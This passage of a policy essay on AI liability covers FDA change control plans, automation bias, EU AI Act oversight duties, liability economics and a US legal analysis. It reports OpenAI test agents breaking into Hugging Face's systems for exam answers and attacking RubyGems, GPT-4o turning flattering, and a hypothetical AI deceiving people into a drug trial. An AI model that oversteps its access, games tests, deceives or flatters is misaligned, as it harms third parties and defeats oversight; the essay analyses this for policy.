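American regulators of medical devices address retraining more directly. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes it expects to make to an AI device and how it will test them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The agency issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

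According to the surgical white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the modifications, sets out a protocol for making them with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker of the MRI software that was supposed to learn from radiologists' corrections could propose in its plan to retrain the model every six months on corrected scans. It could also promise to keep the old version in service whenever the new one missed more tumours in a fixed set of test scans.

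*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports on an update to Fibresolve, an AI system that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The developer updated the model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The retrained version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share without the disease whom it correctly clears). The developer kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, so the model could not score well by recognising patients it had already seen. Before putting the update into use, the developer also had to compare its results for subgroups of patients with those of the previous version, which guards against a better average hiding a decline for, say, older women.

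Few manufacturers had such plans before the 2025 guidance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one, including 15 in radiology. The count does not distinguish manufacturers that found a plan too hard to write from those that did not intend to retrain.

The approach suits a device with a narrow purpose and a measurable target. The wholesaler's agent might qualify, since its developer could promise that no retrained version would misread more than one order in 1,000 from a sample not used in training. A general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent of sensitivity and specificity, because people use it to write poems, check contracts and ask about chest pains. Its developer could set targets for some of those uses, but a harmful change may appear in another without anyone planning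 it, as when OpenAI's GPT-4o became more flattering.

Htin would apply the idea in negligence law by holding developers to a continuing duty to monitor and update their models. A developer that failed to patch a known weakness would be treated like a carmaker that failed to issue a recall. Htin argues that courts can expect faster repairs from AI developers because they can send updates over the internet, while a recall involves moving thousands of cars. Htin is right that updates are quicker to deliver, but understates how long the repair itself can take, because checking that a retrained model has not become worse at something else may take weeks.

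### Liability for knowing the inputs

Kretschmer and colleagues would use liability to make firms prepare to repair their systems. They criticised a draft of the EU's AI Act for listing possible harms and working back to their many causes. They would focus instead on what goes into a model, above all its data. A firm that is liable for a breach of the law has to know what its inputs were and how to retrain the system to correct the breach. It will struggle to do either if it has kept no record of its training data.

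The paper divides responsibility according to where the bad data come from and how often the system changes. A car park might install a camera system that reads number plates and rarely needs updating. If the country changes the layout of its plates, the developer should have to supply a new version. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss. When a chatbot keeps learning from its users, people can deliberately feed it false information, and both developer and deployer can do something about it, so they should be jointly liable. For such systems the paper proposes a duty to correct unlawful outputs quickly, which developers could not pass to their customers by contract. Developers could escape liability only by disclosing enough about their inputs.

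This proposal rewards good records without requiring a regulator to approve every change. It would also help a deployer such as New York, which had no practical way to correct the model underlying MyCity. It is less clear that it would lead to the right repair. A document's presence in the training data does not show that it caused a particular answer. The paper also accepts that nobody can retrain a large model after each complaint, and expects developers and deployers to find quicker fixes together. Some failures also have little to do with data quality. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in search of exam answers were not working from out-of-date information, and a perfect inventory of their training data might not have shown OpenAI how to stop them from doing it again.

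### Testing with the people who will use it

A well-maintained system can still cause harm if its users misunderstand it. Medical device makers have an established method of testing for this, called human-factors validation, which the FDA set out in 2016 in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*. The manufacturer first lists the tasks users perform and identifies the critical ones, where a mistake or omission could cause serious harm. It then tries out early designs on small groups and changes whatever confuses them.

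The final design then goes through a validation test. The manufacturer recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients, and none of them can be its own employees. Participants get the same training as real users, followed by a gap so that they have time to forget some of it before the test. They perform the critical tasks in realistic conditions while observers record mistakes and near-misses without helping. Interviewers then ask the participants what they thought was happening. If the design contributed to a dangerous mistake, the manufacturer should change the design and test again. Adding a warning to the manual is a weaker remedy because it relies on users remembering the warning.

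A test with 15 people is enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. If 5% of users would make a certain mistake, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it is 1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or about 54%. If 1% of users would make it, the chance falls to about 14%. Validation therefore has to be combined with monitoring after release.

To test the model that ranks emergency patients, a developer could recruit nurses from several hospitals, including some who work nights. One critical task would be to notice when the model has put a dangerously ill patient near the bottom of the list. The testers would plant such errors and count how many the nurses caught. The errors would have to be rare, because a nurse who sees one every ten minutes will stay more alert than one who sees one every month. Even a careful test would probably overstate how vigilant the nurses would be on an ordinary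 ward.

The same exercise would have quickly exposed the problem with MyCity, because the critical task was to recognise unlawful advice and few of its intended users could have done so. Better instructions could not have fixed this, so the city would have had to restrict the chatbot to answers a lawyer had checked, or send people to an official page.

It is hard to determine who will use a general-purpose model and what they will do with it. A developer can test a model with teenagers, accountants and people in distress, but its customers will build products for groups it never considered. Much of the evidence on safe use therefore has to come from deployers, who know the job and the staff. The developer can give them what they need to run the test, including a frank account of where the model tends to fail.

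### Instructions and oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes a similar division for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and systems used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly, and to give them instructions. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may become dangerous, and the measures that allow people to oversee it. They must also give its expected lifetime, the maintenance it needs and any changes the developer has planned in advance. On paper, Article 13 requires much of the evidence of maintainability that a deployer would want.

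Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Depending on the risk and setting, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The developer builds in the necessary measures where feasible and otherwise identifies measures for the deployer to take. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 was yet binding in late 2026.

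Kretschmer and colleagues thought the oversight duty in the draft was highly problematic, and their objections still apply to the final text. People cannot check every output of a large or fast system, so overseers have to take samples, and samples miss rare failures. If ten of 100,000 outputs are dangerous and a reviewer reads 200 at random, the chance of seeing any of the ten is about 2%. The people best able to judge an output are experts, whose time is expensive and who are unlikely to find the work interesting. On this view, oversight is useful mainly for finding errors that recur often enough for somebody to notice a pattern.

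These are good reasons to doubt that one person can supervise a fast agent or a chatbot with millions of users. They are weaker when a radiologist reviews each scan or a nurse reviews each patient. In those jobs, effective supervision depends on whether the reviewer will disagree with the machine when it is wrong.

### Accepting wrong advice

Experiments suggest that reviewers often will not overrule a system. In a 2016 study that Htin cites, a robot guided people during a simulated fire. Every participant followed it instead of leaving by a clearly marked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier.

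Professionals make the same mistake in their own fields. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group, which had only five members, did better with wrong suggestions but still fell from 82% to 45.5%.

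Explanations of a model's output may not help users much. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 American hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI advice. Advice from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. With these images, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, even when the highlights pointed to irrelevant features.

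*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. The trial randomly assigned them to receive advice from ChatGPT that was either free of errors or wrong in three of six cases. The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The trial was small, but it gives some reason to doubt that keeping people aware of automation bias, as Article 14 aims to do, will protect anyone by itself.

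The three medical experiments undermine a common safety claim, that a model's errors matter little because a qualified person checks them. A developer that relies on this claim should have to show how many planted errors the qualified person catches. The experiments do not measure how much harm automation bias does in hospitals, because all three used prepared cases and far more bad advice than a marketable product would give. They also do not show that doctors should work alone. On Jabbour and colleagues' averages, clinicians would do about as well with the system as without it if about one case in five came with the biased model's advice and the rest with the standard model's. If bad advice is rarer than that, the system helps on balance.

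### The operator who takes the blame

If people cannot reliably catch a machine's errors, a law that makes them responsible for doing so may only give the developer somebody to blame. Htin describes such an operator as a "liability sponge". The standard example is from Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and hit and killed her. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

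The driver was plainly not doing her job, but Htin argues that the job was badly designed. People who watch a mostly reliable system gradually stop paying attention, an effect psychologists call vigilance decrement. It affects trained professionals too. Before the crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in 2021, the pilots failed to check their engine instruments for several minutes while the automatic throttle malfunctioned. Social workers who use software to assess risks to children have a different problem. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child dies, but also for following the software if it discriminates.

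The objection is strongest when a system detects what people cannot. A hospital may buy a model because it finds tumours in patterns of pixels that no radiologist can perceive, which means the radiologist cannot verify those findings. If a court still treats the radiologist as the last safeguard, the developer has less reason to improve the model.

Htin's reply is to keep the oversight duty but add duties for the firms around the operator. Deployers would have to design the job around human limits. For example, a court system that offers judges a risk score could make them write down their own reasoning before they see the score, then ask them to reconcile any difference. Deployers would also have to train staff on how the system fails as well as how it works. Htin also wants systems to show when their outputs are uncertain and which data influenced them. The results from Jabbour and colleagues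 give reason for caution about showing influential data, since highlighted images did little to protect clinicians from bad advice. Having people record their reasoning first seems more promising because it changes the order of the work, but a developer should still test it with real users.

Htin proposes a rebuttable presumption against developers. After an unexplained harm, a court would presume that the developer had been negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This would stop developers from simply blaming the operator. But the rule shares a weakness with Bryson's audits, because a firm can follow every step of a standard and still sell a system that nobody can supervise. The rule would be tougher if developers also had to produce results from tests with representative users.

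Another reply is that the AI Act already rightly puts much of the burden on developers. Article 14 requires them to build systems that people can oversee, which is different from telling an operator to be vigilant. A nurse who missed an error could point to a cluttered screen or a misleading score as evidence that the developer had not complied. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, American courts would have similar questions to consider. How much this helps the nurse depends on whether anyone examines the design after an accident, or only the actions of the person who clicked "accept".

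Htin also proposes that deployers report serious failures and near-misses to a central database, so that a developer could not call a fault unforeseeable once others had recorded it. Operators such as nurses and drivers are often the only people who see a near-miss, and they will keep quiet if reporting it can end their careers. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a report does not in itself increase a manufacturer's liability, and operators would need similar protection.

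## Does liability make developers spend more on control?

Version records, rehearsed rollbacks and trials with night-shift nurses cost a developer money before anyone gets hurt. Liability gives the developer a reason to spend that money if it expects to pay more in damages without these precautions. Economists worked out when this reasoning holds for factories, drivers and drug makers, and much of their analysis applies to AI developers.

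### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for most of a day. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless. He compared the burden of adequate precautions (B) with the expected harm, which is the probability that the barge would break away (P) multiplied by the size of the resulting injury (L). The owner was at fault if B was less than P × L. The burden of keeping a man aboard during working hours was small compared with the danger in a crowded wartime harbour, so Hand found the owner partly responsible.

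Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so economists compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Judges and juries ask what a reasonable person would have done. The economists' comparison is one way to think about that question, but courts rarely put figures on it. For an AI model, the cost of the precaution is often the only figure anyone could estimate well. An engineer can price a monitoring system, but too few powerful models have been released to show how often one leads to a disaster.

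### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer plans to release an agent that has a 0.4% chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm to strangers. The expected harm is 0.004 × $5 billion, or $20 million a year. The developer could spend $12 million a year on controls, such as spending limits outside the model and staff who watch it around the clock. These would cut the chance of this harm to 0.1% and the expected harm to $5 million a year.

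The controls cost $12 million and prevent $15 million of expected harm, so they are worth buying from society's point of view. A court that knew this and applied the Hand formula would find the developer negligent for releasing the agent without them. But the developer's decision depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for.

| Rule | Yearly cost to developer with controls | Yearly cost without controls | Does it buy them? |
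|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $17 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Negligence, victims always prove the failing | $12 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Negligence, victims prove it 30% of the time | $12 million | $6 million | No |
| Strict liability, developer can pay only $1 billion | $13 million | $4 million | No |

Under strict liability, a developer that buys the controls spends $12 million on them and expects to pay $5 million in damages, for a total of $17 million. Without the controls, it expects to pay $20 million in damages, so buying them saves $3 million.

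Under negligence, a developer that buys the controls has taken reasonable care, so it pays only the $12 million and owes nothing for any harm that still occurs. If it leaves them out and victims can always prove it was negligent, it expects to pay the full $20 million, so it buys the controls under this rule too.

But victims may prove the failing only 30% of the time, perhaps because the evidence is in the developer's own records. Going without controls then costs the developer an average of 30% of $20 million, or $6 million, which is half the price of the controls. The controls are cheaper only if victims succeed more than 60% of the time.

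Strict liability does no better if the developer can pay only $1 billion. Without controls, the developer expects to lose 0.4% of $1 billion, or $4 million. With controls, it expects to lose 0.1% of $1 billion, or $1 million, and it also spends $12 million on the controls, for a total of $13 million. The victims bear the other $4 billion of harm, so the developer doesn't count it when deciding.

### How much of the risky activity firms undertake

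Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, found in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that both rules can lead firms to take the right amount of care, but that negligence encourages them to do too much of the risky activity. A careful developer owes nothing under negligence, so it can ignore the remaining $5 million of expected harm when it decides whether to release the agent.

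If the agent would earn the developer $14 million a year before these costs, and nobody else gained from it, releasing it would make society $3 million worse off (14 − 12 − 5). The developer would still release it under negligence, because it would make $2 million, but not under strict liability, because it would lose $3 million.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, does not expect courts to find that releasing an AI model was itself negligent, though in principle they could. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil predicts that they will likewise consider whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, without asking whether it should have built such a model at all.

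Strict liability also has a weakness, Shavell argues, because victims who expect full compensation have less reason to limit their exposure to the risk. A wholesaler that could recover every loss from its agent's developer might let the agent place ten times as many orders. The case for strict liability is stronger when the victims are strangers, such as Hugging Face, who had no say in the activity. Weil adds that strangers, unlike dissatisfied customers, can't put pressure on a developer by taking their business elsewhere.

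### Harms too large to pay for

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses judgment-proof firms, which could not pay the full damages a court would award. The damages a firm cannot pay do not deter it. In the invented example, the controls cut the chance of disaster by 0.3 percentage points. Under strict liability, they are worth $12 million to the developer only if it would lose at least $4 billion in a disaster, because 0.3% of $4 billion is $12 million.

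Under negligence with certain proof, the threshold is only $3 billion, because a developer that buys the controls avoids liability altogether. A firm that could pay $3.5 billion would therefore buy the controls under negligence but not under strict liability, so strict liability does not always give developers a stronger reason to buy them.

The largest developers could probably pay $5 billion. Weil is more worried about an accident that kills a million people. At $10 million per death, the damages would come to $10 trillion, which no company or insurer could pay. Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a developer, the developer has no financial reason to care how much larger it might be.

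Weil would make developers pay for these risks when smaller accidents reveal them. He imagines an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a drug with dangerous side effects. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some are badly hurt. A company could afford to compensate these patients. But the accident also shows that the developer released a system that deceives people in ways nobody intended, and a more capable system with that fault might cause a catastrophe. Weil would have the court award punitive damages for this larger risk on top of the patients' compensation.

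To see how this would work in the invented example, suppose that ten smaller accidents with the same cause happen for every $5 billion disaster, and that each does $10 million of damage. The yearly chance of a small accident is then 4% without controls and 1% with them. The developer can pay $1 billion, so each disaster would leave $4 billion unpaid, or $400 million for each small accident.

If courts add $400 million in punitive damages after every small accident, a developer without controls expects to pay $16 million a year in such damages. Expected compensation for disasters and small accidents brings the total to about $20 million. With controls, the total is about $17 million, including the price of the controls, so the developer buys them, as it would if it could pay for the whole disaster.

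The method works only if there are enough small accidents for each catastrophe. If there were only two, each punitive award would have to be $2 billion, more than the developer could pay. Weil says that if there were 1,000 such "warning shots" per catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount a firm can insure. With ten, the effect would probably be too weak to deter the most extreme risks. He accepts that a model might behave well until it had a chance to do serious damage, and says that if warning shots prove rare, governments may need to approve models before release.

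Someone also has to sue before a developer can be held liable. The July breach looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, since the agents might have done far worse, but Hugging Face is not suing for now. A court hearing such a case would have to estimate the size and likelihood of a disaster that never happened, and Weil acknowledges that researchers still need to develop methods for this.

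The US Constitution may also limit the awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much larger than nine times the compensation would be lawful. The ratio in the example is 40 to one.

Weil thinks liability would leave some problems unsolved even with punitive damages. Basic safety research helps every developer, so each will do too little of it, even if developers pay for all the harm their own systems cause. He suggests encouraging this research with prizes and subsidies. Some contributions to risk are also too indirect for a lawsuit. If one company publishes an advanced model and its rivals respond by rushing out dangerous products, the victims could not realistically sue the first company.

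### The bankruptcy of Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to AI characters. Several families sued the company, alleging that its chatbots contributed to their children's suicides or self-harm. In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the company had agreed in principle to settle, as had Google, which had rehired the company's founders. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October.

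Character.AI puts some of the blame for its bankruptcy on its legal troubles, but it might have failed without any lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that mentions high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the chief executive, Colin Adams, also referred to operational problems. According to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and complained about the cost of computing power and AI talent as well as its legal bills.

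The lawsuits and investigations did make the company harder to sell. National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* reports that the company's investment banker approached 28 possible buyers before the bankruptcy. The buyers liked the product and its audience but saw the legal disputes as a serious obstacle.

On 2 December the company announced two sales. Smirks and Pangs, a new firm, would buy the app and the business for $24.7 million in cash, and Disney would pay $20 million for a technology licence, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the first bid at more than $32 million because it includes non-cash payment. The cash from both sales would cover five to six months of the company's earlier losses.

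Neither sale was final in early December. On 3 December, state attorneys general who oppose the sales asked the judge to postpone the approval hearing by a week (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

The families may have to wait with the other creditors to be paid. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, an article on a small German site that cites Reuters, says the January settlements were neither final nor paid when the company filed for bankruptcy. National Law Review explains that bankruptcy generally stops private lawsuits and debt collection. States can still seek orders against harmful conduct. A court can also let a buyer take the assets free of claims about the seller's past, although the buyer is still responsible for what it does afterwards. A new owner could therefore keep running the chatbots while the old company's victims share whatever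 money is left with its other creditors.

This case is only a partial example of the judgment-proof problem. The settlement sums are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the claims exceed what the company can pay, and its bankruptcy does not automatically release Google. The theory also concerns decisions made before any harm occurs, so the case would fit fully only if Character Technologies had spent too little on protecting children because it had little to lose. These reports do not establish that. The company restricted open-ended chats for minors as legal pressure grew, which suggests that lawsuits can change a developer's behaviour, though in this case only after children had died. The case also shows that an AI company with about 12 million active users can have very little money when claims arrive.

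### The case for negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that a general rule of strict liability would reach too far. If a model taught programming so well that a beginner learned to break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents, the rule would make the developer pay for the theft. Ramakrishnan also considers a university that carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would make the original developer pay for a resulting misdiagnosis unless the developer had reason to distrust the university.

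He thinks these problems are worse for general-purpose models. The maker of a system that only reads X-rays can list most of the ways people might misuse or alter it, but the maker of a model that writes code, gives advice and carries out tasks for users cannot. The maker of the general-purpose model will also struggle to insure against misuse it cannot foresee.

Ramakrishnan is mainly concerned about benefits that the developer cannot charge for. In the invented example, strict liability kept the agent off the market because it earned $14 million and cost society $17 million. Suppose it also brings $10 million a year of benefits to people who pay nothing for them. Releasing it would then be worth $7 million to society (14 + 10 − 17), but under strict liability the developer would still lose $3 million and so would hold it back. Under negligence, the developer would buy the controls and release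 the agent. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on whether the benefits developers cannot charge for are larger than the harms that remain when they take reasonable care, and nobody has measured either.

Weil responds to the general worry about lost benefits by arguing that if AI's benefits are as large as its supporters believe, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and continue at much the same pace. Liability would slow them down only when the expected damages came close to the benefits, which is when society should want them to be cautious. This is a good answer for benefits that customers pay for, but it does not address Ramakrishnan's point about benefits that nobody pays for.

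Weil has a better answer to the misuse examples, because a Rhode Island bill he helped design is much narrower than general strict liability. It would make the developer pay when a model does something that would be wrongful if a person did it, provided that neither the user nor any firm that adapted the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer of the programming tutor would owe nothing, because the user meant to steal.

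Negligence is hard to prove, and in the earlier example the controls were not worth their cost to the developer when victims won only 30% of the time. Ramakrishnan would let a jury find a developer negligent from the model's behaviour alone when the model has clearly malfunctioned. If a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, for example, the family would not need an expert to explain where the developer's testing went wrong. He thinks families in such cases could usually find other evidence of carelessness, but that having to find it makes lawsuits more expensive and settlements smaller. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Either version could raise the 30% success rate in the earlier example to more than 60%, but only when the malfunction is obvious.

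He also considers product liability, which would miss many harms from models that a developer never sold, including stolen models and those it uses internally. The July breach involved an unreleased model, so product liability might not cover it. Negligence, by contrast, covers any activity that creates a foreseeable risk of injury.

But Ramakrishnan does not think any kind of liability is enough. A developer that investigates and discloses its models' dangers may produce evidence for people who sue it, so the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason not to look. Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests is an example. The review revealed what had happened to any lawyers that three organisations might hire, and a company more worried about damages might never have searched. Strict liability would ease this problem somewhat because victims would not need evidence of carelessness, but a developer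 could still avoid paying by keeping quiet about intrusions nobody else had noticed. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance.

Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Weil wants courts to impose it and argues that they already can, by treating frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity, one that is uncommon and can cause great harm even when people are careful. Chatbot use is now common, but only a few firms train frontier models, so his argument is more plausible for training than for use. If Calo is right, strict liability would need new legislation.

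### Would liability slow innovation?

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, AI policy writer Dean Ball argues that innovative American technologies have often had limited liability, citing COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media. Software has mostly escaped liability too, because its harms are seldom physical, its makers disclaim responsibility in their contracts, and lawyers have struggled to define what a careful programmer does. Ball fears that lawsuits could bring the industry's dynamism to "a dramatic halt".

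His list shows that innovation can thrive where liability is limited, but it doesn't show that the limits caused the innovation. Cars and most medicines have kept improving without such limits.

Ball doubts that AI developers can keep software's traditional protection from liability for long, and is unsure that they should. As a compromise, he suggests that a central regulator could set standards in exchange for limits on developers' liability, or that firms that followed industry best practice could be protected from lawsuits. Weil would object to the second idea because the best known practices may not be enough to make a powerful model safe. In that case, he thinks the responsible decision may be to wait, and a developer protected from lawsuits would have less reason to do so.

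Ball is more drawn to contracts that AI systems would negotiate for developers and their customers. A developer might agree to cover most of a florist's losses but a smaller share of a hospital's. One of his readers objected that the main dispute is about people who have no contract with the developer. Ball suggests that the contracts could also compensate bystanders, but Hugging Face would have had no part in negotiating the amount.

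He excludes catastrophic risks from this scheme. He says the evidence suggests that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent such harms, because managers tend to avoid thinking about them. He cites no study for this, although the judgment-proof problem would also weaken the incentive. If he is right, heavy liability could hold back useful products and still do little to prevent the worst harms.

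### Evidence from other industries

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) studied a sudden rise in liability in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by a small American company called Vitek began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont successfully defended most of the lawsuits but spent tens of millions of dollars doing so. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants also alarmed large chemical companies, which stopped selling their materials to makers of permanent implants.

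Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants fell by roughly a third after 1990, relative to patents for other medical devices. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly, so the damage to innovation was among their customers, the implant makers.

The AI industry has a similar structure, with a few large developers supplying models to thousands of smaller firms. If a small medical software company went bankrupt, patients might sue the developer of the underlying model, and the developer might stop serving hospitals. But DuPont earned almost nothing from implants and could leave the market at little cost, whereas selling access to models is many AI developers' main business. DuPont also had no control over the implant's design, while an AI developer can often make its model safer. The study is therefore most relevant to small, risky markets and to harms caused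 by customers' changes to a model. It also counted patents, which do not show whether the lost inventions would have been safe.

Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found a more mixed effect in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*. They compared large American manufacturers' research spending in the early 1980s with the cost of liability in their industries, which they estimated from insurance data. Research and new products tended to increase with liability costs when those costs were low or moderate, but to decrease when they were very high. For the average firm in the sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing methods, which suggests that firms were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits.

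This is the most encouraging evidence for supporters of moderate AI liability. But insurers could calculate premiums from the long accident records of the firms in the study, and AI developers have no such records. The comparison between industries may also reflect other differences, since makers of risky products might need more research anyway. And research spending is a poor measure of spending on control, because an AI developer could spend the extra money on making its models more capable.

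Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell (2010) looked more directly at safety in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. They argue that for widely sold products, the benefits of liability may not justify its costs, because makers already fear losing customers, regulators set safety standards, and many victims have insurance. They reviewed studies of cars, small aircraft and a childhood vaccine, and found no good evidence that lawsuits had made these products safer. They also estimate that for every dollar a victim receives, about another dollar goes to legal costs. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that this argument undervalues what liability achieves, including the chance it gives injured people to hold a manufacturer to account.

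A later study of small aircraft found that liability can even make accidents more likely. In 1994 Congress ended most of the manufacturers' liability for these planes once they were 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that accidents then became about 14% less likely for those planes. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care when they could no longer expect to sue the maker. The wholesaler might likewise watch its purchasing agent more closely if it had to bear the losses. But a pilot can decide not to fly at night, while the users of an AI system often cannot tell when it is wrong, as the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment showed.

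Polinsky and Shavell's argument applies fairly well to a chatbot that mainly harms its own subscribers, at least if they can recognise the harm and cancel. It applies poorly to harm done to strangers, who have no subscription to cancel. There are also few safety regulations for frontier models that could take the place of lawsuits.

Their point about legal costs does apply to AI, and it can reverse the result of the invented example. Strict liability led the developer to buy the controls, which reduced the total cost to society from $20 million to $17 million. But if paying $5 million in damages adds $5 million in legal costs, the total rises to $22 million, which is more than the $20 million cost of the harm with no liability and no controls. Legal costs might be a smaller share of the damages in a single enormous case. Negligence, if courts applied it accurately, would avoid most of the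 legal costs because victims would have little reason to sue a developer that had bought the controls.

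## What must an injured party prove in the United States?

Hugging Face has said it will not sue OpenAI for now. It could still sue later, because the main federal hacking law gives victims two years from discovering the damage to bring a civil claim. It would have four main options: negligence, product liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and computer-crime law. Each would require it to prove something different about OpenAI's controls. The first three belong to state law, and a court might well apply California's, since OpenAI is headquartered there.

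### Negligence

In a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the break-in, and that the loss is of a kind the law compensates.

The evidence that OpenAI was careless is fairly strong, since its staff let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June. Hugging Face would still need to show what a reasonable developer would have done instead. Axios observes that norms for safe AI development are still emerging, so a jury would have few established practices to compare with OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI could also point out that models from Anthropic and Meta broke into real systems during tests. But a common practice can still be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a gale because the tugs had no working radios to receive the storm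 warning. He did so even though few tug owners supplied radios.

An earlier incident might make the breach look more foreseeable. In May 2026, RubyGems, a registry of shared software, suffered an attack involving hundreds of packages. The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), reports that independent researchers later traced the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, and that OpenAI is investigating. If OpenAI knew at the time that its agents were involved, it could hardly argue that the July breach was unforeseeable. If OpenAI did not know, Hugging Face would have to argue that a careful developer would have noticed.

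Whether Hugging Face can prove causation depends on which failing it alleges. If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 27 June, the agents could not have attacked on 9 July. Hugging Face would find it harder to prove that more staff or a better monitor would have prevented the attack, because they might have missed it too. OpenAI could argue that the agents got in through a weakness in Hugging Face's own systems. In California, this would reduce the damages but not defeat the claim. If the clean-up cost $2 million and the jury put 20% of the fault on Hugging Face, OpenAI would pay $1.6 million.

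The type of loss may be the biggest obstacle. The clean-up cost Hugging Face money, but nobody was hurt, and American negligence law generally does not compensate people for purely financial losses caused by a stranger. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover income they lost after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes. Hugging Face would argue that the agents damaged its property by running malicious code on its servers, but courts have not agreed on whether altered data counts as damaged property. An emergency patient who became sicker because a model ranked them too low would not face this obstacle, because their injury is physical.

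### Product liability

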